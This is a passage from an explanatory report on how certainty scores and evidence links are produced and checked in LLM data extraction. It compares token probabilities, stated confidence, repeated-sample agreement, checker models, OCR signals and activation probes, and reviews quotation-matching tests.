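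Abbasli and colleagues' results show that recalibration can go wrong. On trivia questions, AUROC stayed at 0.789 for GPT-4 and 0.765 for GPT-4o after both temperature and Platt scaling, as expected. For Llama-3.1 it moved from 0.532 to 0.505 after temperature scaling, which can't reorder scores, so something besides the scaling must differ between those two results. More worrying for a user, Platt scaling more than doubled ECE for GPT-4 (from 0.101 to 0.232) and GPT-4o (from 0.090 to 0.232), although the paper's text describes lower ECE for every model. A team that didn't test the recalibrated scores on held-out facts would have used the worse scores.

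### Calibrated scores and calibrated text

The theorem in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, first released in 2023, is about a different probability from the certainty score discussed here. Despite the paper's title, the theorem is not a reason to avoid calibrating that score.

A language model gives a probability to every text it might write. Kalai and Vempala call the model calibrated if the pieces of information it writes with probability *z* appear, on average, in a share *z* of real text. Their definition concerns the probability that someone would write a statement, whereas a certainty score is the probability that a statement already returned is correct.

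"Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate" gives the example of a post reporting that Alexa Wilkins had a tuna sandwich at a certain restaurant last Tuesday. Suppose a model learns from *n* documents, each containing at most one such fact and no errors, and then writes without a prompt. New lunches keep appearing in real text, so a calibrated model must give some probability to lunches it has never read about. It cannot tell which of these took place. Because there are far more possible lunches than real ones, nearly all of that probability goes to false ones.

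The amount of probability at stake comes from an old statistical estimate: the share of future facts that will be new is close to the share of facts seen exactly once so far. Kalai and Vempala prove that, with a probability of at least 99% over the choice of training documents,

false statements ≥ facts seen once − miscalibration − 300 × (facts ÷ possible falsehoods) − 7/√*n*.

The first three terms are rates: the share of the model's statements that are false, the share of training facts that appear once, and the model's distance from calibration. The last two terms are tiny for large training sets and for kinds of fact where falsehoods vastly outnumber truths. If half of all lunch posts report something that appears nowhere else, a calibrated model will invent about half of the lunches it writes about. The proof assumes that unseen statements are, on average, equally likely to be true,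 so it doesn't cover arithmetic or other facts that follow rules. *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (2025) tested the bound empirically. It found that the strength of the relation varied widely with the model and the data, and drew conclusions only about the direction of the relation.

The key assumption doesn't hold for extraction, because the model is given the document. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) gives the publication of *The Shining* in 1977 as a fact that a model can learn only through repetition, since no rule would predict the year. A model given the book's copyright page doesn't need to have learned the year. Kalai and Vempala themselves see no clear statistical reason why a model must make errors about a supplied document, since a system that can check statements against the source can drop the false ones. No theorem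 requires such checks to miss errors, but real checks do miss some, such as 412 in place of 388.

Even where the theorem applies, it doesn't rule out calibrated certainty scores. If a model describes a lunch that never happened, a scoring method can still correctly give that claim a low score, such as 0.001.

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) extends the result to models that answer prompts and can reply "I don't know". It argues that errors are inevitable only for base models, which are trained only to predict text. A system that looked up a fixed set of questions in a database and otherwise answered "I don't know" would never state a falsehood, but it would be badly calibrated in the theorem's sense because its output wouldn't resemble real text. The *Nature* version, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai,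 Nachum and colleagues, 2026), accordingly concludes that well-behaved models "should be poorly calibrated". A customer comparing extraction products could badly misread that phrase, which uses "calibrated" in the theorem's sense. The 2025 paper also notes that its measure of calibration uses a single cut-off and is weaker than ECE.

Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, prove that giving up calibration isn't enough to stop a model from inventing things. Under the same kind of assumptions, a model that gives any probability to statements outside its training data will almost certainly give some to false ones. But they too assume that nothing distinguishes the true unseen statements from the false ones, whereas an invoice shows which statement about its total is true.

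The two kinds of calibration are connected when the score comes from the model's own answers, as in Nakkiran and colleagues' method of asking 50 times. Base models learn by minimising log loss, a proper scoring rule. Suppose that, on some set of questions, a model gives its most common answer 70% of the time but that answer is right only 60% of the time. Shifting some probability to other answers would lower the loss, and Nakkiran and colleagues argue that training makes such easy improvements. This works only if the model can predict, before it starts writing, how often it will give each answer, which would explain why step-by-step reasoning disrupts calibration. In more than 650 tests on trivia and mathematics, nearly all the base models that answered directly were well calibrated.

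Chat training often makes a model less well calibrated. Nakkiran and colleagues compared three versions of one Mistral model. The base version and a version trained further on example answers had both learned from log loss, which is a proper scoring rule. They were better calibrated than the third version, which was trained to produce the answers people prefer, a method that doesn't use a proper scoring rule. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) compared six base models with their instruction-tuned versions. Tuning raised accuracy by 3.7% on average, but it also raised ECE by 13.1%, and putting the questions in chat format added another 2.7% to ECE. Nearly all the models that companies use for extraction have had this kind of training, so their raw probabilities need checking against labelled facts before anyone reads them as certainty scores.

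## Where certainty scores come from

A system has to compute a certainty score before anyone knows whether the fact is right, so it needs observable signs of error. These can come from the extracting model, a second model or the page. Each kind misses some errors, often including the one in the trial example, where the model returns 412 people randomised and the report gives 388.

### Token probabilities

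Before a language model writes each token, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The score that takes the least computation summarises the probabilities of the tokens the model writes, usually by averaging their logarithms and converting the result back into a probability. Suppose a model writes 388 one digit at a time, with probabilities of 0.99, 0.98 and 0.60. The score is 0.83. In a ten-digit account number with one digit at 0.60 and the other nine at 0.99, the score would be 0.94. One wrong digit makes either number wrong, but the longer number scores higher because the same doubtful digit has less effect on the average.

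This score measures how predictable the wording was, given the prompt, the document and everything the model had already written. A model that has confused screening with randomisation can give 412 a probability close to 1, because after that mistake it only has to copy the number. Kumar describes the same problem with scanned pages. If optical character recognition (OCR) software misreads a blurred 388 as 338, a model that faithfully copies 338 will give it a high probability. A correct answer can also get a low score, for example when the model divides its probability between two ways of writing the same date.

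Token probabilities are even less informative when a model reasons before answering. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) planned to compare token probabilities with the confidence that models state in words. They found that once a model had written something like "therefore the answer should be C", the token C was almost certain to follow. The probability then mostly measures whether the model will repeat its own conclusion.

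Many providers don't release these probabilities, so Goh and Mueller had to leave them out of their tests on GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro.

Kumar tested the average on 267 invoice fields extracted by GPT-4o, of which 71 were wrong. AUROC was 0.705, and every field scored above 0.5, so a threshold of 0.5 would have sent nothing to a reviewer. A program trained on 1,072 labelled fields, using a more detailed summary of the token probabilities, reached an AUROC of 0.880. Its inputs included the lowest token probability, the spread of the probabilities and how widely the model had divided its probability among alternatives at each step. Token probabilities evidently contain useful information that their average leaves out.

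### Stated confidence

A user can also ask the model how likely its answer is to be right. This works with any model and uses a few extra tokens. It became popular after Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Just Ask for Calibration*, found that the probabilities chat models stated were often better calibrated than those estimated from how often the models repeated an answer. They asked GPT-4 each trivia question ten times and used the share of the most common answer as a score, which gave an ECE of 0.078. GPT-4's stated probabilities gave an ECE of 0.024. On science questions, stated probabilities were hardly better than the shares (0.201 against 0.219), but ECE fell to 0.056 when the model had to give four guesses with a probability for each, much as thinking of alternatives reduces overconfidence in people.

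Michael and colleagues ran a more thorough test and preregistered it, meaning they committed to an analysis plan in advance. They gave six sets of questions to 11 models from 2024 and 2025. The models' stated confidence averaged 88%, while their accuracy averaged 79%.

The average combines overconfidence on some tasks with underconfidence on others. On logic puzzles from a law school admission test, GPT-4o's stated confidence was 86% and its accuracy was 36%. On questions about a reading passage, which are closer to extraction, the stated confidence of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 was 76% and its accuracy was 98%. All the models except the smallest were underconfident on the reading questions. Confidence changes less than accuracy does, so it is too high on hard questions and too low on easy ones. Psychologists have long observed this pattern in people and call it the hard-easy effect.

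Hard and easy question sets also differ in subject and format, so Michael and colleagues built a test that varies only the difficulty. They tell the model a person's sex and an age the person has already reached. The model guesses the age at death and states how likely the guess is to be within a given number of years of the truth. US life tables give the actual probability. For a margin of one year, the models stated 34.2% on average, while the actual probability was 9.6%. For a margin of 20 years, they stated 80.5%, while the actual probability was 92.0%.

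If the same thing happens in extraction, scores will be too close together. The easy fields, which make up most of a typical document, will score a little too low, and the few hard fields, which produce most of the errors, will score much too high. Rounding makes this worse. Chat models without a separate reasoning stage stated a multiple of 5% in 91.4% of their answers to the life-expectancy questions, and reasoning models did so in 61.1%. If hundreds of fields all get 0.95, a reviewer can't use the score to decide which of them to check first.

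One of the question sets resembles checking an extracted fact. The model receives a short passage, a question and a proposed answer, and gives the probability that the answer is right. About half of the answers were wrong. Claude Sonnet 4 gave an average probability of 96%, and o3 gave 54%. A user who switched between these models would have to reinterpret every score.

Newer models have improved, but unevenly. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 200 multiple-choice questions, some of them practically unanswerable, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a given day. Guessing among four options and always stating 25% confidence gives a Brier score of 0.1875. The best models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, reached 0.103, about the same as a human volunteer with internet access and a minute per question. Five models did worse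 than guessing. The worst, at 0.367, was Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, one of the newest Google models in the test and the sort of cheap model a company might use to process documents in bulk.

Some of the leading models from July 2026 are almost perfectly calibrated on average, at least on one task. *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026) reports that most models from June were overconfident, by up to 29 percentage points, but that GPT-5.6 Sol's average confidence was within 0.1 points of its accuracy. But its confidence was only 8.5 points higher when it was right than when it was wrong, so its scores don't help much in finding the wrong answers.

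The evidence from work with documents is less encouraging. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, Sánchez (2026) gave six models a folder of synthetic financial documents and 41 questions that required linking facts from several of them. Accuracy was between 83% and 89% when the folder held only the relevant documents and between 68% and 81% when it held everything. The models stated the same confidence whether they were right or wrong. In a separate quiz about charts, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro both stated about 98% confidence on average, but one got 97% right and the other 84%. The test is small, and its author works for a company, but *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) came to a similar conclusion from a very different task. For five of six leading models, stated confidence either had no useful relation to whether an answer was right or tended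 to be higher when the answer was wrong. Average confidence differed reliably from model to model, so a score was a better indication of which model had answered than of whether the answer was right.

GPT-4o's stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.692 on the invoices. Both the stated confidence and the average token probability were above 0.5 for every field, whether correct or wrong.

### Agreement between repeated answers

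When a model is uncertain, its answers to the same question may vary. Kumar had GPT-4o extract each invoice field five times, varying the randomness of its token choices, and used the share of matching answers as the score. The AUROC was 0.744, a little better than the two cheaper methods, at five times the cost. With five samples, the score can take only six values, from none in agreement to all five, so large groups of fields share the same score.

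A more basic problem is that agreement can't reveal an error that the model makes every time. Tian and colleagues also tested GPT-4 on questions about common misconceptions, where the wrong answer is one that people often repeat. The ECE of its agreement score rose from 0.078 on trivia to 0.445 on these questions. The ECE of its stated confidence was also high, at 0.350. In extraction, anything in the layout or wording of a document that misleads the model once will probably mislead it again. If the model takes the first number in the trial sentence as the answer each time, all five samples will return 412, and the score will be 1.

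Asking the second time in a different way can help, because the second answer may then go wrong for different reasons. In Kumar's system, ExtractConf, one prompt asks for a value for each field in a list, and the other asks the model to scan the page and list any relevant values it finds. The first prompt encourages the inventions described earlier, whereas the second tends to make the model overlook values that don't stand out. If the first prompt produces a purchase-order number and the second doesn't, the number may be an invention. The whole document takes two calls, however many fields it has.

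In *Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency*, Wang, Khalid and colleagues (2026) measure how consistent a model's explanations are. They tell the model to assume a claim is true and explain why, then to assume it is false and explain why. If the model has learned that Canberra is the capital of Australia, it will mention Canberra in both explanations. If the two sets of explanations contradict each other, the model is probably adapting them to the prompt. A separate program estimates the probability of contradiction for each pair of explanations, and the consistency score is one minus the average probability.

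The method combines this with a score based on the difference between the probabilities of the words "true" and "false" in the model's verdict. The combination was better calibrated than stated confidence for every model and dataset tested. On scientific claims, it reduced Gemini 2.5 Pro's ECE from 0.235 to 0.129. Each part captured only some of the useful information. However, the verdict score is set to 1 whenever the two most probable tokens express the same verdict. If the model gives "True" a probability of 0.35, "true" 0.33 and "False" 0.32, the score is therefore 1, meaning complete certainty. The models also judged claims about the world from memory, so these results don't show how well the method would work when the model is given the document.

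### A second model as checker

A system can give the document, the instructions and the finished record to a second model and ask what is wrong, rather than asking the extracting model about its own work. The second model doesn't have to produce its own answer first, and if the prompt makes it look for objections, it has a reasonable chance of detecting that 412 follows the word "screened".

How to divide the work is less obvious. A separate call for each field is accurate, but a record with 50 fields then needs 50 calls, and one company told Goh and Mueller that this had run into its provider's usage limits. A single call that scores all the fields is cheap but less accurate. A single call that judges the record as a whole tends to overlook errors in particular fields. Goh and Mueller's method, CONSTRUCT, makes five calls at the same time, each with a different prompt:

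| Prompt | What the checker returns |
|---|---|
| Argue that the record may be wrong, then judge it | a score of 0–100 for the whole record |
| Look for faults in each field | a score of 0–100 for each field |
| Say how certain each field is | one of five ratings for each field, from "Certain" to "Likely Incorrect" |
| List the fields that are wrong, incomplete or unreliable | the list and a score of 0–100 for the whole record |
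| Weigh the evidence for each field | a list of doubtful fields and a score of 0–10 for the whole record |

The program converts all of these to numbers between 0 and 1. The five ratings become 1, 0.75, 0.5, 0.25 and 0. A field that appears on a list of doubtful fields gets 0.1 from that call, and a field that doesn't gets 0.9. Each field then has four scores, two from the calls that rate it directly and two from the lists, and its final score is their average.

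If all the calls return in time, the lowest possible score is 0.05, the average of 0, 0, 0.1 and 0.1. The empty company field in the Crestview sentence got this score, so every call must have found the error. The highest possible score is 0.95, which most correct fields in the published examples received. The invented insured object OBJ-000001 got 0.25. In a harder case, a message described a seminar that had moved "NE Northeast". The reference label for the direction was "Northeast", but the model returned the whole phrase, and the checker gave it 0.75, a score many users would accept.

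To score the whole record, the method averages five numbers. Three are the whole-record scores, and each of the other two is the harmonic mean of one call's field scores (the number of fields divided by the sum of 1/score). A harmonic mean falls sharply when any one score is low. If 19 fields score 1 and one scores 0.05, the ordinary average is 0.95 but the harmonic mean is 0.51. The harmonic mean therefore suits a record that counts as wrong if any field is wrong.

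Goh and Mueller used GPT-4.1-mini, a small and inexpensive model, to check records produced by five models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro. On all four of their test sets, CONSTRUCT had the highest AUROC for whole records, whichever model had produced them. It also found wrong fields better than a checker that made a separate call for each field. These results also held on a more practical measure, the share of errors a reviewer would find by opening as many of the lowest-scored items as there were errors. Leaving out any one of the five calls reduced AUROC by 3.2% to 5.7%, while adding a sixth improved it by less than 1%. A weaker model can therefore help find a stronger one's mistakes, at least when it checks them in several ways.

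The advantage may well be smaller elsewhere. Goh and Mueller work at Cleanlab, whose business is finding such errors, and they prepared the test sets themselves. The rival checkers used a well-known general prompt that covers helpfulness, depth and creativity as well as accuracy. With a strict prompt about accuracy, they might have come closer.

Goh and Mueller say they designed the scores to detect errors, not to be calibrated. A field with a score of 0.95 has passed every check, but it is not necessarily 95% likely to be correct. If a checker reads the same faulty text as the extractor, it can't detect that the text differs from the scan.

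### Agreement with the document

The remaining evidence outside the model comes from the page, where a program can check whether the extracted value appears, how many times it appears, and how legible that part of the page is. OCR software helps measure legibility because it gives a confidence score for each word it reads. ExtractConf finds the words that match the extracted value and the label beside it, and records the OCR confidence for both. It also measures how sharp the image is there, how many other words on the page resemble the value, and the distance between the locations the model gave for the value in its two readings.

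ExtractConf combines 40 such measurements, including the token probabilities and the comparison between the two readings. A standard program that builds many small decision trees learned from the 1,072 labelled fields how to turn them into one score. Kumar then tested different groups of signals on the other 267 fields:

| Signals | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.692 |
| Average token probability | 0.705 |
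| Agreement of five samples | 0.744 |
| Position and sharpness, trained | 0.814 |
| Agreement of the two readings, trained | 0.828 |
| Detailed token statistics, trained | 0.880 |
| OCR signals, trained | 0.896 |
| Everything except the second reading, trained | 0.911 |
| Everything, trained | 0.928 |

Kumar concludes that extraction errors come from the document rather than the model, because the OCR signals did better than the token statistics. But the difference is only 0.016, and with 71 wrong fields in the test, chance could move any of these figures by several hundredths. The conclusion is also unlikely to hold for documents that were never on paper, which have no scanning errors to detect. For example, OCR software would read the 412 in the trial report perfectly and with high confidence.

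The table more strongly supports a different conclusion, that much of ExtractConf's advantage over the simple methods comes from learning what errors look like in a sample of similar documents. All but the first three methods in the table used labelled data. Moving from the average token probability to the trained token statistics accounts for 0.175 of the total gain of 0.223, without using any evidence from the page. A company without labelled examples can't expect the same improvement.

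Kumar reports that 99.1% of fields are correct if a user accepts the 80% with the highest scores, but that is impossible on this test set. Eighty per cent of the 267 fields is 214, and only 196 of the 267 were correct, so accuracy could be at most 92%. The 99.1% figure must come from a smaller group of fields. The full system ranked fields well, but its raw scores were poorly calibrated, with an ECE of 0.199. Recalibration on held-out fields reduced this to 0.034.

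Kumar, who works at Perfios, another company in this business, also tested the system on 828 fields from shop receipts without retraining it. AUROC fell from 0.928 to 0.858. That is a moderate drop for a new kind of document, but receipts are a lot like invoices. Less similar documents cause much bigger problems, particularly for scores based on what happens inside a model.

### Internal activations

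Each layer of a language model computes a long list of numbers, called activations, for every token in a text. The activations determine what the model writes, but much of the information in them never reaches the output. A probe is a small classifier trained on the activations for many facts that people have marked as right or wrong. It learns which combinations of activations go with errors.

A probe trained on a model's activations can judge an extracted fact better than the model's own answer does. Harikrishnan and colleagues gave Qwen3-VL-4B, a small open-weight vision model, a page and the values that Gemini 3 Flash had extracted from it, and asked it to answer yes or no on whether each value was correct. Its answers were right for 69.1% of fields, which is poor, since always answering yes would have been right for 60.0%. Using the model's answer as a score gave an AUROC of 0.729, while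 a probe trained on its activations at the moment of answering reached 0.929.

*LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026) suggests that training can help a model express some of this hidden information. The training rewarded justified confidence and penalised confident errors. The trained model still made mistakes, but it was more often unsure when it was wrong, and its reasoning was no less accurate. According to the paper's analysis of the activations, the model already contained a signal of its own reliability, and the training made it express that signal more clearly.

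A probe needs access to a model's activations, which commercial providers don't offer. Harikrishnan and colleagues avoided this problem by reading a second model's activations instead. *Grounding Probes* (2026) describes a similar approach for longer text: an open "observer" model processes the output of any other model, and a probe on the observer predicts whether the output contains unsupported statements. The probe did well, scoring 0.859 when averaged over the separate tasks. Its headline score, with all the test data pooled, was 0.894, but this is higher partly because some tasks and models produce more errors than others, so the probe can raise its score by recognising the task. When the writing model made errors in only about 10% of its outputs, the probe's F1 at finding them was about 0.40. Extractors are usually more accurate than that, so their errors would be even harder to find.

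*Grounding Probes* also points out that the same annotation rules produced both its training and its test labels, so a probe could do well by learning the annotators' habits rather than detecting unsupported statements. An earlier study, *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (2025), compared several detectors of this kind and found that none worked consistently. On data unlike their training data, they did little better than chance. Simple probes did about as well as elaborate ones, which suggests that the classifier's design isn't the problem.

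### Separate scores for the value and its link

Most of the methods so far score only the value. VERDICT, which Harikrishnan and colleagues built at Quantiphi, also scores the evidence link. Gemini 3 Flash extracts the values, then Qwen3-VL-4B writes the coordinates of a box around each one. As Qwen3-VL-4B writes them, VERDICT records the probabilities of the coordinate tokens, the model's activations, and a numerical description of the image inside the box. It also runs OCR to check whether the words in the box match the value and to count the other places on the page where the value appears. A small neural network, trained on 75,469 labelled fields, turns these measurements into two scores, the probability that the value is right and the probability that the box is right.

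With token probabilities alone, AUROC was 0.730 for values and 0.681 for boxes on documents like those used for training. Adding the activations and the image description raised these to 0.914 and 0.906. These figures are for Qwen as released, before any training in finding boxes. Adding the OCR check instead raised AUROC to 0.848 for boxes but only to 0.773 for values.

A model's activations while it draws a box can indicate whether the value is right, probably because the model has to compare the claimed value with the page in order to look for it. The value score worked just as well on the 8,854 fields for which the model drew the box in the wrong place, with an AUROC of 0.918, so it can't depend on finding the right place.

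However, the value score's AUROC was 0.05 to 0.13 lower when a form had several fields of the same type, such as two dates or three names. This is the same kind of confusion as in the trial example, where either of two counts of people could be entered in one field. The box score had no consistent problem with such fields. A user can find them in the schema before processing any documents, and it would be sensible to have a reviewer check more of them.

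### New kinds of document

When Harikrishnan and colleagues trained Qwen on 10,500 documents with marked boxes, its share of correct boxes on familiar documents rose from 42% to 85%. But the training also changed how well the box scores worked on the two unfamiliar kinds of document, shareholding notices and registration forms for foreign agents. The table shows the AUROC of the trained model's box scores.

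| Signals | Familiar documents | Shareholding notices | Registration forms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | 0.759 | 0.644 | 0.714 |
| Token probabilities and OCR check | 0.797 | 0.778 | 0.765 |
| Token probabilities and activations | 0.861 | 0.598 | 0.697 |
| All of them | 0.867 | 0.636 | 0.739 |

Activations are the most valuable addition on familiar documents, but on both new kinds they make the scores worse than token probabilities alone. Leaving them out and keeping the OCR check works best there, so a developer who chose the signals by testing on familiar documents would pick a worse combination for the new ones. Activations still improved value scores on new documents, but on the shareholding notices they raised AUROC only from 0.531 to 0.591, which is too low to be of much use.

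Harikrishnan and colleagues describe the signal as still present in the activations, but in a different place. Suppose the activations were just two numbers. On familiar documents, wrong boxes come with a high first number, so the probe learns to use the first number and ignore the second. On the notices, wrong boxes come with a high second number instead. The old probe no longer works, even though the activations separate right boxes from wrong ones as clearly as before. Someone with some labelled notices could train a new probe that worked.

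The real activations are lists of 2,560 numbers, but the test follows the same logic. Harikrishnan and colleagues trained a simple probe on middle-layer activations from familiar documents and applied it to the notices. Its AUROC was 0.493, no better than chance. The same kind of probe, trained on labelled notices and tested on other notices, reached 0.911. The two probes relied on essentially unrelated combinations of numbers. For the OCR check, the choice of training documents made almost no difference (0.797 against 0.799), probably because a match between the words in the box and the value means much the same thing on any page. Harikrishnan and colleagues note that this shows the information is still there, but doesn't prove that the displacement causes the loss of accuracy.

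If it is there, a few labels should be enough to find it again, and for box scores they were. Continuing to train the scoring network on 117 labelled fields from ten notices raised AUROC from 0.641 to 0.905. On the registration forms, 124 labelled fields raised it from 0.675 to 0.829. Each gain was about 80% of the gain from using all the available labels. Training a new network on the same number of labels worked less well, so what the system had learned from familiar documents still helped. As described earlier, the effects on value scores were mixed.

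Changing the extractor mattered much less than changing the documents. When Harikrishnan and colleagues replaced Gemini 3 Flash with the less accurate Claude Haiku 4.5, the scores still worked on familiar documents and failed on the same new ones. A company may be able to keep its scoring system when it replaces its extraction model. Before it starts processing a new kind of form, it should label a sample of those forms.

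The summary statistics for one result on the notices are misleading. With Qwen as released, the full system's box scores had an AUROC of 0.980 and an ECE of 0.006, better than anything in the table, but the model had found the right box for only 117 of 6,229 fields, about 2%. The system correctly gave nearly all the boxes a very low score, so it was well calibrated. It also scored most of the few right boxes above most of the wrong ones, so its AUROC was high. But a user who accepted boxes scored 0.5 or more would have accepted only about 1% of them, and more than a third of those would have been wrong.

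The trained model had an AUROC of only 0.636 on the same notices, yet at the same threshold a user could accept 77% of the boxes, of which 68% were right. That isn't accurate enough to go unchecked either, but a reviewer could use the boxes to find the right place most of the time. The two AUROCs aren't comparable, because each was calculated on a different set of boxes, and it is easy to tell right boxes from wrong ones when almost all of them are wrong.

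Harikrishnan and colleagues also tested a version without the vision model. It searched the OCR text for each value, drew a box around the match, and computed both scores from nine simple facts, such as how closely the text matched, how often the value occurred on the page and how long it was. This version was clearly worse on familiar documents, where a user could accept 21% of its boxes at a threshold of 0.9, compared with 67% for the full system. On the shareholding notices, 83% of the boxes it scored 0.9 or more were right, compared with 67% for the full system, although fewer boxes reached that score. The notices are printed forms on which most values appear exactly as the extractor returns them, so a text search works well. The simple method may be the safer starting point for a new form of that kind with no labelled examples.

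## What a link to evidence has to establish

The link in the trial example leads to a real sentence, "412 people were screened and 388 randomised", but that sentence doesn't support the extracted value of 412. An evidence link can meet up to five conditions, listed here from the weakest to the strongest:

1. The source exists, and a reader can open it.
2. The quoted words are in the source.
3. The words are at the place given, such as a page, a table cell or a box.
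4. Read in context, the words support the fact.
5. Nothing else in the document overturns that support.

The trial example fails the fourth condition. The outdated figure from the share-holdings report fails only the fifth.

| Condition | "412 randomised", linked to the trial sentence | "Holding worth 181,170", linked to page 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Source exists | yes | yes |
| Words are in it | yes | yes |
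| Words are at the place given | yes | yes |
| Words support the fact | no, 412 is the number screened | yes, the table gives this value |
| Nothing overturns it | does not arise | no, a later table replaces this one |

A program can check the first three conditions. The fourth requires a person or another model to read the passage. The fifth is the hardest to check, because the evidence against a fact may be many pages from the linked passage, as it is in the holdings report.

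*When fluency outpaces provenance*, an article about health misinformation, distinguishes whether a source exists, whether it supports the claim and whether it is adequate for the reader's purpose. It argues that the citations people see on screen often show only that a source exists. In extraction, whoever chooses the documents usually decides whether they are adequate, but adequacy has to be judged again when a model searches the web for its own sources.

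### Checking the words

A check that quoted words are in the source has to allow for small differences, because PDFs break words across lines and models tidy up what they copy. *Verifiable by Construction* (2026), which tests how well models back up clinical claims with quotations, therefore accepts three grades of match. An exact match has the same characters as the source. A normalised match may differ in capitals, spacing, list bullets and the style of dashes and quotation marks. An elided match contains an ellipsis, and its fragments must appear in the source in the same order. Fragments shorter than ten characters don't count, and at least two must remain.

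The rule for elided matches can accept a quotation that misrepresents its source. "412 people were … randomised" would pass because its two fragments are long enough and in the right order, yet it seems to prove the false fact. The rules in *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) would reject it because they require one unbroken stretch of text with at least two words and eight characters.

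A failed match doesn't prove that the model made something up. *A Registry-Bound LLM Pipeline for Evidence-Grounded Trait Extraction* (2026) checked 5,427,588 quotations about plants and animals and found 90.12% word for word in the source text. Some of the rest were correct but failed because they contained quotation marks, which the database stores with a backslash in front. *Ontology-Guided Knowledge Graph Construction from Structured Metadata and Climate Science Publications* (2026) used approximate matching and counted every failure as a hallucination. With a cut-off of 80% similarity, 7.7% of the evidence passages failed, but leaving out text about tables and figures reduced this to 1.4%. Many of the failures probably came from how the software converted tables and figures into text.

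Looser matching resolves most of these cases. *Understanding before verifying* (2026) first looks for a sentence identical to the model's evidence sentence, then for one that contains it or is contained in it, and finally for one that shares enough words with it. Fewer than 0.1% of the evidence sentences failed all three steps. *Using a Human-AI Teaming Approach to Create and Curate Scientific Datasets* (2026) describes a system that shows users how closely each extracted value matches the text. Users could easily mistake this match score for a certainty score, even though 412 would get a perfect match.

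### The 102-article test

Recent models are very good at copying text and much worse at judging what it shows. The clearest evidence comes from *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (Al Kalbani, Schultz and colleagues, 2026), which tested AI tools against a published review of research on the Spanish plume, a weather pattern associated with severe storms in western Europe. Of the 102 articles it covers, the review classifies 84 as mentioning the term only in passing and 18 as discussing it substantially.

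The coding agents Codex (running GPT-5.6 Sol) and Claude Code (running Claude Opus 5) received all 102 articles, as did Google's NotebookLM, which answers only from documents that a user uploads. Each of the three tools filled in 17 columns for every article, including a supporting quotation and its page number. A script then looked for each quotation on the cited page and in the rest of the article, ignoring differences in hyphenation, line numbering and spacing.

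| | Codex | Claude Code | NotebookLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quotations given | 100 | 101 | 101 |
| Word for word in the article | 100 | 101 | 94 |
| Word for word and on the page given | 100 | 98 | 42 |
| Substantial articles classified correctly, of 18 | 18 | 18 | 18 |
| Passing mentions classified as substantial, of 84 | 66 (79%) | 34 (40%) | 65 (77%) |

NotebookLM's other seven quotations came from the right articles, but it had dropped or changed words without marking the change. Some of its page numbers referred to pages of the PDF and others to the printed pages of the journal. The script accepted either numbering, but 52 of the 94 accurate quotations still weren't on the page NotebookLM cited.

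Codex met the second and third conditions whenever it gave a quotation, yet it classified 84 of the 102 articles as substantial when only 18 were. Its agreement with the review was barely better than chance, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.09, where 1 is perfect agreement. NotebookLM also scored 0.09, and Claude Code 0.34. A quoted sentence containing "Spanish plume" proves that an article mentions the term, but whether the article discusses it in depth depends on the rest of the text.

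The tools also had trouble with a more specific question, whether an article describes a trough of low pressure ahead of the cold front. The review marks seven such articles. NotebookLM found six of them but wrongly included 33 others, Claude Code found four and wrongly included ten, and Codex found one and wrongly included none.

How much discussion counts as "substantial" is partly a matter of judgement, and Al Kalbani and colleagues treated every departure from the review as an error. More detailed criteria in the prompt might have brought the tools' answers closer to the review. The researchers tested one topic, ran each tool once and used the versions available in July and August 2026. The quotation results are less open to dispute, because anyone can check the quoted words against the source.

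The same tools then each wrote a synthesis of the literature, with a source and page for every claim. Codex quoted nothing, and every quotation from Claude Code that the reviewers checked was accurate. NotebookLM used two quotations and gave the wrong location for both. One was a real sentence from a referee's comment on an article's manuscript, but NotebookLM cited it to the article itself, with a page number that doesn't exist there. Two experts, who did not know which tool had written which synthesis, found all three largely accurate but short on insight. They also caught errors that no check of quotations would find, such as a claim that a warm air current brought cooler air.

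### Quotation, paraphrase and inference

A passage that supports a fact may state it in the same words, as when 388 appears in both the passage and the field for the number randomised. It may state the fact in a different form, as when the model converts "February 12, 2024" into 2024-02-12. Or the fact may follow from the passage only with a further step, such as adding two numbers or applying outside knowledge. Each added step gives a reviewer more to do after opening the link, and an interface that shows only a highlighted passage doesn't show those steps.

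*Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* turns this distinction into rules. One model proposes quotations for or against a claim, and another model audits them. The auditor must reach the same conclusion as the proposer and confirm that it checked the context and that the quotations cover the whole claim. It also names the type of inference, and the program accepts only direct and numerical inferences. If no evidence passes, the system gives no verdict. The requirement to cover the whole claim would catch a lost qualification, as when a link supports "recovered" but not "60% of everyone". But the program only checks that the auditor gave these confirmations, so the rules won't catch the error if the auditor misreads "screened".

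Labels need definitions to be useful. Al Kalbani and colleagues told their tools to label each statement in the syntheses as a direct finding, an author's interpretation or an inference across articles, but did not define the third label. Both experts found the labels unclear. Labelling worked better when Claude Code listed questions for future research, because it separated the gaps that authors had named from those it had inferred. Readers can check the named gaps by opening the articles, but have to assess the reasoning behind the inferred ones.

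Some researchers grade support on a scale, which suits long answers better than extracted facts. On such a scale, the trial sentence partly supports "412 people were randomised", because it is about the right trial, contains the right kind of number and mentions randomisation. For someone entering the number into a database, partial support like this is an error.

### Facts with no single passage

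The correct answer in Zhang and colleagues' document, 254, needs links to 192, 27 and 35 and to the rules for choosing them. A link to only one of these numbers would be accurate but incomplete. The survey *Attribution, Citation, and Quotation* (2025) also distinguishes measures of whether content can be traced to evidence from measures of whether the citations are correct and complete.

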